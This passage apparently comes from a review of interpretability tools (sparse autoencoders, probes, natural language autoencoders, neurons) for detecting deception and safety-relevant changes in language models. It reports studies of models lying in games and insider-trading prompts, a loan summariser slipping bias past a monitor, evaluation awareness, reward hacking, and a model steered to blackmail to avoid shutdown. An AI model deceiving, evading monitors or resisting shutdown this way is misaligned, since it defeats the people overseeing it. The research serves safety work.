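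The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a model falsifies test results, and its activation contains 1 unit of a deception feature and 1 unit of a test-results feature, at right angles. Two latents, one for each feature, would add 2λ to the penalty. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activation with an activity of √2, which adds only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a specific latent for falsified test results, and the general deception latent stays at zero when a developer would want it to be active. A top-k SAE has no such penalty, but training still favours using one of its k places instead of two.

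### How much depends on chance

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched latents between the two SAEs in each pair to maximize average similarity, and counted a match as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the decoder directions.

Dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had labels that predicted their activity well, so the differences are not just noise. A developer might get a clear warning from one dictionary and find no corresponding latent in another of the same size.

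*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a more reassuring interpretation. Across many models and SAE designs, the latents that recurred carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of text. The latents that did not recur may also differ less than they appear to. If a model represents something in a plane, two SAEs can describe that plane with different pairs of latents, just as two maps of the same town can use grids set at different angles. Gerasimov and colleagues found that such subspaces recurred even when the individual latents did not.

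This makes the differences less worrying for a summary of what a model usually does, but it is less reassuring about a fault that appears only after a rare trigger. A latent for that trigger could have almost no effect on average but a decisive effect when the trigger appears. A sensible precaution is to train several dictionaries and compare their subspaces as well as their labels, though this multiplies the compute needed.

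An informal count suggests that dictionaries can miss safety latents too. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* took 22 published safety latents from Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary and looked for related ones in the largest. It found counterparts for seven, including latents for biological weapons and drug-making, but none for the other 15, which included betrayal, phishing and spying. Seven is a minimum, because a commenter doubted that the published list of safety latents was exhaustive and gave 80% odds that a search of the full dictionary would find at least some of the missing 15.

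### Tests with random networks and random directions

If an SAE finds features that training put into a model, it should do worse on an untrained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random parameters. A language model labeled 100 latents from each SAE, then tried to identify from the labels which tokens activated each latent.

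In the largest model, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained one. When the researchers replaced the representation of each input token with fresh noise, the scores fell to near chance. Labels for a random network can score well because its input is still real text. The word "poison" produces similar activations each time it appears, so an SAE can learn a latent for it and a language model can label that latent correctly, even though the network has learned nothing about poison.

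In the later layers of the trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random networks still responded to only one or a few. Among the smallest models, the random networks also scored noticeably worse than the trained ones. A developer checking safety training should therefore trust a latent that responds to many descriptions of poisoning more than one that responds to a single word, even if their labels score equally well.

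Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. In one version, each latent's direction started at random, and its cosine similarity to that starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or more during training. On Gemma 2 2B, these dictionaries scored 0.87 for label quality, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out a concept with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact in the model's output without changing others.

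These numbers are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem, because the directions were not very random by the end of training. Requiring a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction still lets a latent turn by up to 37 degrees. A latent that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with that feature, which is very high in a space where two random directions are nearly perpendicular. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6, and reconstruction in one design fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The fixed directions still did about as well as trained ones at picking out concepts, probably because some of the 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, and recommend requiring new designs to beat these baselines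 clearly.

### How much better dictionaries could help

Some of these problems depend on the design of the SAE. When all 3,200 artificial features were equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a similar design, recovered three. But Paulo and Belrose found that top-k dictionaries varied more between training runs than the older kind trained with a sparsity penalty. Larger dictionaries also varied more, although longer training reduced the variation. A developer may have to choose between recovering more features and getting the same features when the SAE is retrained.

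That choice is hard to make without knowing the true features. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) compared top-k SAEs on a tiny artificial model. With four active latents, the SAE recovered all 22 of the features that the model represented. With 13 active latents, its reconstruction error was about 34 times lower, but it recovered only 11% of those features on average. A later run with 13 recovered 18 of the 22, so the size of the gap is unreliable, but lower error did not guarantee a better dictionary. This fits the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which states that functional behaviour does not guarantee feature reproducibility. Absorption also seems hard to prevent by design, since earlier work that Bal reviews found that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

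Choosing better training text is probably the most practical improvement. A commenter on the count of safety latents reports that an SAE trained only on chess data produced only chess features, and recommends including many texts that show the behaviour of interest. Templeton and colleagues likewise wanted to add the kind of dialogue Anthropic uses to fine-tune Claude. The reward-model experiments described earlier support this, since an SAE trained further on safety data identified much more influential examples. This approach works well for verifying a change specified in advance, but nobody knows which text to add when the fault is unknown.

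### Labels that fit only the strongest activity

Even when a latent is in the dictionary, its label may describe only a small part of what it responds to. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that Anthropic's own rating method usually scored the text as irrelevant to the bridge when the Golden Gate Bridge latent was active. By the author's reading of the graph, the label fitted fewer than 10% of the latent's activations, and those were all strong ones.

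That doesn't prevent steering the model with very high values, but it would cause many false alarms under a rule that stops a model whenever a "code error" latent is active. Raising the threshold would remove some false alarms but also miss some errors.

A commenter replies that strong activations affect the model's predictions more, so counting every activation equally exaggerates the problem. That seems right, but weak activations can still distort comparisons before and after training, which often average a latent's activity over all tokens. The average for a "deception" latent could rise because of thousands of slightly stronger activations on text unrelated to deception. Developers could check this by reading the texts on which the latent's activations rose.

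### When a model lies and the deception latents stay inactive

Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying, and each needs different evidence. A latent that is active on stories about liars shows that the model represents lying. If steering with a latent makes the model lie, the model is capable of lying. A latent detects actual lies only if it is active when the model deceives someone without steering, and usually inactive when the model is honest.

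*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden teams. The prompt contained an invented record of earlier rounds and told the model it was the secret leader of one team. The other players then demanded to know which team it was on. A rule forbade lying, but the next president could pardon anyone who broke it. All 38 models lied at least once.

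The researchers examined public SAE latents for Google's Gemma models as the models told these lies. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most cases. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The researchers also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents related to deception, but the model kept lying about its team. Suppressing a latent for bananas stopped it from mentioning bananas, so steering could control at least some topics.

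Labels like "misinformation in news contexts" describe texts about deception, so perhaps nobody should have expected those latents to be active when a model bluffs in a game. This explains the result, but it is also a reason not to rely on such labels to check for dishonesty. The evidence is preliminary because some models played only a few times. The researchers also chose latents for steering by searching the labels, so they could have missed one that controlled the lying but had an unhelpful label.

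DeLeeuw and colleagues had better results when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading, then compared its average SAE activity when it made the trade with its activity when it refused. The two groups separated clearly in plots. However, the latents that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "quantity fields in structured data". These latents may have tracked whether the model was placing an order, which is already visible in the reply. A better test would compare honest and dishonest trades of the same size and format.

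### The missing examples of deception

A latent's inactivity during a lie is evidence against its label only if the model was trying to deceive, which is hard to establish. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* explains why knowing more about a model's mechanisms might not be enough to establish it. Calling something deception is an intentional description, because it refers to what a system believes and wants, whereas latents and circuits belong to an algorithmic description of how the system computes. Recognising deception from even a detailed algorithmic description would still require a rule for deciding which computations count as trying to deceive.

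One reader objected that the post overstated the problem. In the discussion, an author agreed that some intentional states might have simple counterparts inside a model, as refusal seems to, but rejected the assumption that every important state must have one. The disagreement is partly about how to do research. Researchers can look for a deception direction and see whether it works, but they need examples of deception to test it on.

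Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack such examples. They care most about strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A poker player does this when bluffing, whereas an opossum that plays dead misleads others by instinct.

It is often unclear whether a language model's misleading output is planned or habitual. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided them. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned this, or it may have learned a habit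 of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities. An inactive deception latent would be a false negative in the first case and correct in the second. The same doubt applies to sleeper agents, which may only be responding to a trigger.

Role play creates another ambiguity, including in the Secret Agenda game. A model that lies about its team may be trying to mislead the other players, or it may just be continuing a story in which its character lies. Prompts can also change what a model believes, so an answer may be honest even if it contradicts the model's other answers.

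Researchers can reduce these doubts by changing the situation and checking whether the behaviour changes too. If the loan model stopped writing harsher summaries once it had no monitor to get past, that would be some evidence of strategy. Smith and colleagues also consider looking for statements that a model believes to be false, which avoids questions of motive, or using its written reasoning to label examples. They think these approaches are worthwhile but not enough by themselves. Many of their criticisms also apply to detectors that don't look inside the model, such as those that ask it follow-up questions.

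Anthropic collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families, in situations designed to make models deny their abilities, invent reasoning or contradict facts that they otherwise stated correctly. When GPT-5 reviewed the examples with full information about what was true, about a quarter of the labels changed. If researchers had used the original labels to judge a deception latent, it could have looked much better or worse than it was.

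*What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that participants proposed about 30 ways to test lie detectors. In their favourite, one team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task, and another team tries to catch it by using a monitor and questioning it. The first team would know what it had trained the model to do, but not always whether the model did it by reflex.

### Near-perfect matches that are never active

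For simpler properties than deception, researchers can build a model in which they know every feature. Bal did this with a network that received 32 features and had only eight dimensions to store them. It kept 22. Bal found the latent whose direction best matched each feature, presented that feature alone 500 times, and recorded how often the latent was active. Bal then switched the latent off and measured

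specificity = fall in the feature's output / average change in the other features' outputs

where each change in the denominator counts as positive. A specificity near 1 means that switching off the latent does as much to other features as to its target.

The better SAE did well by this measure, with a median of about 134. Each of the 22 features matched one of its latents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. But two of those latents, with similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, were never active when their feature was present. In the poorer SAE, 18 features had a match of at least 0.90, and three of the matching latents were never active.

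Bal's abstract gives a higher figure, up to 77%, from an earlier run of the poorer SAE in which 17 of the 22 best matches were inactive. Most of those matches had not reached the 0.90 threshold, so 77% is not the failure rate among apparently successful matches. The figure for the later run is 17% (3 of 18).

The near-perfect failures arose because the network had stored some features as pairs pointing in opposite directions, as in Elhage and colleagues' earlier experiments. The SAE learned one latent for the line that both features in a pair shared. A latent's activity cannot be negative, so this latent was active for one feature and never for the other. Bal's matching ignored the sign, as is common, so it counted the latent as an excellent match for both.

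Suppose a model represents candour and concealment as opposite ends of one direction. The dictionary might have a latent that is active when the model is candid and none that is active when it conceals something. A developer who ignored the sign could choose this latent as a concealment alarm, and it would stay inactive when the model concealed something. Keeping the sign would reveal this problem, but it would not reveal a latent that points the right way and often fails to rank among the k most active, which Bal saw in the poorer SAE. Developers can catch both problems by checking whether the latent is active when it should be.

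Forcing one of the inactive latents to a negative value produced the missing feature, with a specificity of 310, so that latent was useless for monitoring the feature but excellent for steering it. Bal orders the tests with the easiest and weakest first.

| Test | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The latent's direction matches a known one | The dictionary contains a similar direction | Whether the latent is ever active when the feature is present |
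| The latent is active when the feature is present | The latent responds to the feature | Whether it responds to many other things too |
| Switching the latent off removes the feature's effect and little else | The latent contributes to the output on these inputs | Whether adding it produces the effect, and whether the result holds on other inputs |
| Adding the latent, with the right sign, produces the effect | The latent can change the output | Whether it is active when the feature occurs naturally |

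The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o passed tests of activity and steering, but most of the deception latents in the Secret Agenda game failed the activity test. The first test is hard to apply to either, because nobody knows the true direction for a toxic persona or for deception.

Bal had the same difficulty with a real model, GPT-2 small. For each of 83 concepts, Bal wrote eight prompts with the concept and eight without it, and used the difference in average activations as a substitute for the true direction. Only seven concepts had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.5 to this substitute, and one of those seven latents was never active. Another latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. These results could mean that the dictionary covers the concepts badly or that 16 prompts give a poor estimate of a direction.

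### Effects that do not survive rewording

The ladder does not show whether a causal result holds on other inputs. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested this as part of a five-stage method. The method starts with written predictions, then extracts latents, tests them by intervention, repeats the tests on changed prompts, and measures how well the latents work as monitors.

Munigety applied the method to GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the museum, Tom gave a letter to", where the next word should be "Mary". An SAE trained on these sentences had latents that were very active when a particular name was the answer and much less active when the same name was the giver. The model's preference for the correct name was usually about 3.7, and switching off one of these latents lowered it by an average of 0.7 to 0.9, depending on the test. The latents contributed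 to the answer but weren't necessary for it, since the model still chose the right name 98% of the time when Munigety switched off 15 of them together.

Among ten latents, the most selective were not the most influential, and the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With so few latents this could be chance, but it doesn't support the habit of treating the most selective latent as the most important.

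Munigety then reworded the sentences to end with phrases such as "it was Tom who handed a letter to". The latents remained strongly active, but the average effect of switching one off fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For one name, it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. The latents still worked perfectly as monitors on the reworded sentences, but the test was easy because the comparison sentences did not contain the name.

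A refusal latent could likewise be active on every wording of a weapons request but affect the refusal more for some wordings than for others. It could still be a good monitor, but a developer who wants to verify that it causes the refusals has to repeat the intervention for each kind of wording that the claim covers.

### Predicting which latent will steer

Testing millions of latents by intervention would take far too long, so developers need a way to guess which ones matter. In May 2026, Goel and colleagues showed that the usual descriptions of latents help little with this. When one of their prompts asked for the colour of grass, two latents from a related kind of dictionary were active. Both seemed to represent green, judging by the texts that activated them and the words they promoted. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

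The researchers found the difference by looking at which later latents each one influenced. The effective latent influenced latents for naming colours, including one for saying the word "green". The other influenced latents for the numerical codes that web pages use for colours, and suppressing it did change the answer when the prompt asked for the code for green instead.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, one latent could steer the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to rank the latents in each group from most to least likely to be the effective one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the effective latent first, and random guessing would score 0.5.

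| Information given about each latent | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus the later latents it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Given activating texts, the usual basis for labels, Opus did hardly better than guessing. Connections helped, but it was still often wrong. Ten groups is a small sample. The researchers also chose the groups to be confusing, so the scores probably understate how useful labels are for an ordinary mixture of latents. But safety audits often produce lists of similar candidates.

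Goel and colleagues tried this on several latents related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. They used a scenario in which the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to blackmail. Only one latent had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others seemed to concern discussing it. Only that latent made the model blackmail when amplified. A developer with limited time would do well to watch it first, but would still need to find out whether it ever becomes active without steering.

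## Whether other tools do the job better

Even when a latent has an accurate label and a proven effect, a developer might do better with another tool. Researchers have compared dictionaries with linear probes, language models that describe activations in words, and the model's own neurons. A developer can also have a language model compare replies from the old and new versions, without examining the model's internals.

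### Probes for a known target

Suppose a developer wants to detect a user's intent to hurt someone. With enough labelled prompts, the developer can train a linear probe, which turns an activation x into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Training the probe chooses the weights w and offset b that best separate harmful examples from the rest. In the earlier example of an activation with 10 units of chemistry and 1 unit of harmful intent, an SAE could rebuild 99% of the activation and miss the intent. A probe would put most of its weight on the intent, however small, because chemistry also appears in harmless questions.

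In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison on this task. A probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on prompts unlike those in its training data. A single SAE latent could not fit the training examples. A probe that combined about 20 latents worked on familiar prompts but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some of the information about harm.

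Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a broader comparison the same year, on 113 classification datasets. They tried conditions in which a ready-made list of concepts should help, such as very few examples, many wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. SAE-based probes performed best on some datasets. But a developer has to choose a method before seeing the test results, so the researchers also checked whether adding them to a pool of ordinary methods improved the results overall, and found no consistent gain.

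SAEs have also done worse than other methods at steering. On Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, asking for a behaviour in the prompt worked better than any intervention on the activations. In the same models, the difference between the average activations with and without a concept detected that concept better than SAE latents did, and it takes almost no computation to find.

Later work has mostly added to the case for probes. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* described probes that detect reward hacking in real time and at scale. Nanda, the head of the DeepMind team, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a boring technique that works.

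The main argument for dictionaries is that a probe needs somebody to name its target and label examples of it. Before researchers saw models turn malicious after training on insecure code, nobody had a reason to train a probe for villainous characters. OpenAI's researchers used a dictionary to find the toxic persona latent without such a probe, although they did need prompts that brought out the misbehaviour. Kantamneni and colleagues weaken this argument somewhat. They used SAEs to find bad labels and misleading patterns in the datasets, but simpler methods could find them too.

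A developer can use a dictionary to suggest what to look for, collect examples of it, and then train a probe to detect it. This works badly for deception because researchers lack trustworthy examples. A probe is also no better than a latent's label at showing that the model uses the information.

### Putting activations into words

A dictionary can describe an activation only with entries from its list. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to read Claude Opus 4.6's unspoken suspicions has no list. This tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study:

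- The activation verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
- The activation reconstructor reads only that description and tries to reproduce the activation.

If h is the original activation, z the description and ĥ(z) the reconstruction, training lowers the average of

‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because gradients cannot pass through its choice of words. Descriptions that lead to a smaller error get a higher reward, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from ordinary language.

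An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, since it has never met an activation in the place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both models on short analyses of text that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. They measured progress by the share of variance explained:

share = 1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the share is 0.7. The share was typically 0.3–0.4 after the initial training and reached 0.6–0.8 after reinforcement learning.

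The most useful finding in the audit of Opus 4.6 concerned a side effect of training. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". It seemed to treat the user as a native Russian speaker regardless. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples. Researchers would be unlikely to train a probe for this problem beforehand.

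In another case, researchers used an NLA and a dictionary together. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where Opus gave the answer, and they suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. The researchers traced the influence of SAE features on the reply and found that the model relied more on its own earlier answer than on the tool's. They concluded that the model had probably noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone.

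The audit also measured how often the model suspected it was being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never voiced the suspicion, and 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In real conversations on Claude's website, the rate was below 1%. It rose when researchers steered the model towards believing it was being tested and fell when they steered it away from that belief. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in every case.

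These percentages can rank tests, but they are not the probability that the model believes it is being tested. The researchers counted a transcript as aware if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned a test. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, the method would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. It can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario, it found less awareness than the model had openly stated, because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long reply.

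Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions refer to something the model uses. They told Opus 4.6 in its instructions that it would earn a reward for even numbers, and had a user ask for an odd one. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the verbalizer's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation at one token. Opus gave odd numbers more often, and the change was larger than when they added a random direction. But the model's behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

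### An automated audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tools on a complete investigation. They reused the auditing game's model, which had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, but this time the auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, the agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Finding the habits alone, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, did not count as a win.

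| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins in 12–15% of runs, compared with under 3% without it | No reliable gain |
| Everything | More wins | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining data only | No gain, because searching already worked well | No reliable gain |

The SAE had latents for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of a reward-model bias. It was trained on generic text with none of the invented documents that described the biases. In earlier experiments at Anthropic, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training text did include those documents. The new result fits earlier evidence that SAEs mostly miss what is rare in their training text.

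The NLA was trained on the same generic text, but it started as a copy of the flawed model, which had been trained on the documents. It could use what that model had learned, while the SAE had to learn every latent from scratch. This advantage is legitimate, since a developer can always copy its own model, but it means the experiment compares starting points as well as methods.

The choice of layer mattered too. Reward models never appeared in the output of an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, though particular biases did. The researchers also changed the grading rules during development, because the old ones gave too little credit for evidence from the model's internals. The change was reasonable, and they froze the new rules before grading the runs, but the new rules favour the kind of tool they were testing.

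A win rate of 12–15% is a clear improvement but still low. If each run had a 13% chance of success and the runs were independent, ten runs would find the answer at least once about 75% of the time. But eight or nine of the ten reports would typically name some other cause or none, and the developer would have no answer key to identify the right one.

### Why a description might be wrong

An NLA's training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. It does not reward truth, so a false description can score well if it is approximately right. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Further training did not reduce the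 rate of false claims.

The claims that matter most in a safety audit are those that attribute suspicions or desires to the model. Their error rate is unknown because nobody can check them by reading the text, the way anyone can check a claim about the text itself.

The verbalizer is a language model, so it can add its own conclusions. Suppose an activation encodes only an engineer, an affair and a shutdown. A verbalizer whose training data included safety research might add that the scenario looks like a test, even if the model under study did not represent this. A linear probe has far less capacity to add information. The verbalizer's initial training could encourage such guesses, because it used a prompt that had Opus 4.5 describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness".

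The verbalizer might also develop a private code, using odd wordings that the reconstructor can decode but a reader can't. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that little of the information was hidden in the exact wording. The researchers think much heavier training could still produce a code.

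A description can also leave things out. A model may be unable to describe some of its internal states, such as the trigger of an implanted backdoor. An NLA also leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained, so it can miss a small but decisive part of an activation, just as an SAE can.

A dictionary is more convenient than an NLA for comparing a model before and after safety training, because it gives each concept a numerical level that can rise or fall. With an NLA, which produces sentences, researchers have to count how often a theme comes up. They would also want the same NLA to work on both versions of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully.

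Writing about 500 tokens for every activation also takes so much computation that reading all of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. SAEs and probes need so little that a developer could run them throughout training.

### Back to neurons

SAEs and NLAs are extra networks that researchers have to train, and both lose information. A model's own neurons require no extra training and are the same units before and after fine-tuning. Researchers largely stopped using them because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things.

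Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that neurons make more sense if one looks at what they add to the model's running total. In each layer, the neurons together add

Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

where aⱼ is the activity of neuron j and vⱼ is a fixed list of numbers. This has the same form as an SAE's decoder, except that the directions belong to the model itself. The activity can be negative in current models, in which case the neuron pushes the opposite way.

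One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, since the tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, so its output is consistent even though its inputs look unrelated. In about 1% or less of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Each fact is spread over many neurons, but these generally represent concepts related to the fact.

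This helps more with steering than with detection. A safety team that monitored the "John" neuron to detect password cracking would also get false alarms from Bible study. The results from downloadable models in Part 2 of the work fit this. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute. The chosen neurons steered the models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

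They also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original. The fine-tuned models included ones with backdoors, ones with emergent misalignment, and ones that had picked up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. Fine-tuning mostly reused functions the neurons had learned in pretraining, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. If that also holds for safety training, a developer should look for changes in when existing neurons activate rather than for new concepts. But these were model organisms, trained deliberately to show a particular behaviour, and such narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces.

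Groups of neurons may work better than single ones. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* breaks neuron activity down into small sets of neurons that are active together. On Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, the resulting features steered the models better than either SAE latents or directions calculated from labelled examples.

### A challenge to superposition

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) goes further and disputes the main reason for building dictionaries. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped find the example that introduced superposition to the field, a car feature in an image model that seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. According to the essay, nothing later in the network reads that combination back out, so the network was not storing the car there.

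Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will pack unrelated features together. Cammarata tested this on InceptionV1, the image model in which researchers had first studied the problem. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Improving the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, made 99–100% of them easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In the smaller ones, a neuron covered a broader concept, such as many kinds of cars, instead of several unrelated ones.

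In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. About 90% of these halves had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used weaker tools on an older model.

Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as a single concept that branched out. That may explain how the neuron developed, but someone using it as a monitor would still get alarms from all three. The count also depends on how much weak activity one includes.

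*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, reports more exact tests on a newer Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's main layers raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on the strong activations. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and it would be harder to tell a passage about poisoning from one about food allergies. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

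Responding to both pieces in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts much of the evidence but questions whether the techniques apply to commercial models whose designs are secret, and adds that people originally wanted interpretability to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may fail in such situations, and so may an SAE label.

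Another challenge for neurons, probes and dictionaries is that they all treat a direction as one property whose strength varies. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found one direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how far the activation moved along it. Hewitt also found two directions that each steered the model towards one task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

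One could object that these directions are unnatural and that a model may never use them, because Hewitt searched for them by optimisation. Hewitt rejects this objection, since nobody has shown that SAE directions are more natural, but agrees that some directions may behave as the hypothesis says. A safety check should therefore test a direction at the strengths it reaches in ordinary use, especially since stronger steering also reversed the effect of some latents in Claude Mythos Preview.

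### Reading the replies instead

These tools would be of little use for finding what training changed if a language model could find the same changes by reading replies. In the simplest version of this method, both models answer the same prompts, a language model proposes differences between the two sets of replies, and another run tests each proposal on new replies.

Direct comparisons with dictionaries have had mixed results. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* used an SAE to turn replies into lists of concepts, then compared the lists and found larger differences than a language model did, at between an eighth and half of the cost. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) then improved the language-model method, which performed about as well as an SAE-based one and usually described the differences more abstractly. An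 abstract description may be more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new model flatters people more.

In the first of these studies, the SAE analysed the text of the replies and did not compare the two models' activations. On the 33 model organisms discussed earlier, comparing activations worked much better than questioning the models, though narrow training probably exaggerates that advantage. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had realistic training, comparing output scores alone revealed the same growing suspicion of tests as the SAE did.

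Reading replies works best for changes that are common and visible. If a fault appears on 1 prompt in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that none of 1,000 replies will contain it. Looking inside the model then helps only if the fault leaves some trace on the other prompts. The toxic persona latent showed that such traces can exist, but a backdoor might leave none until its trigger appears.

### Two teams change direction

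The two best-known industrial interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on whether very capable AI turns out well, prefers those where interpretability researchers have an advantage, and measures its progress with experiments.

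*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning. Researchers would use more complex methods, such as SAEs, only when those fail. The team had already given SAE research a lower priority because of its own negative results on detecting harmful intent. The paper still allows projects driven by curiosity, but advises researchers to limit their time on them and check the results on a proxy task.

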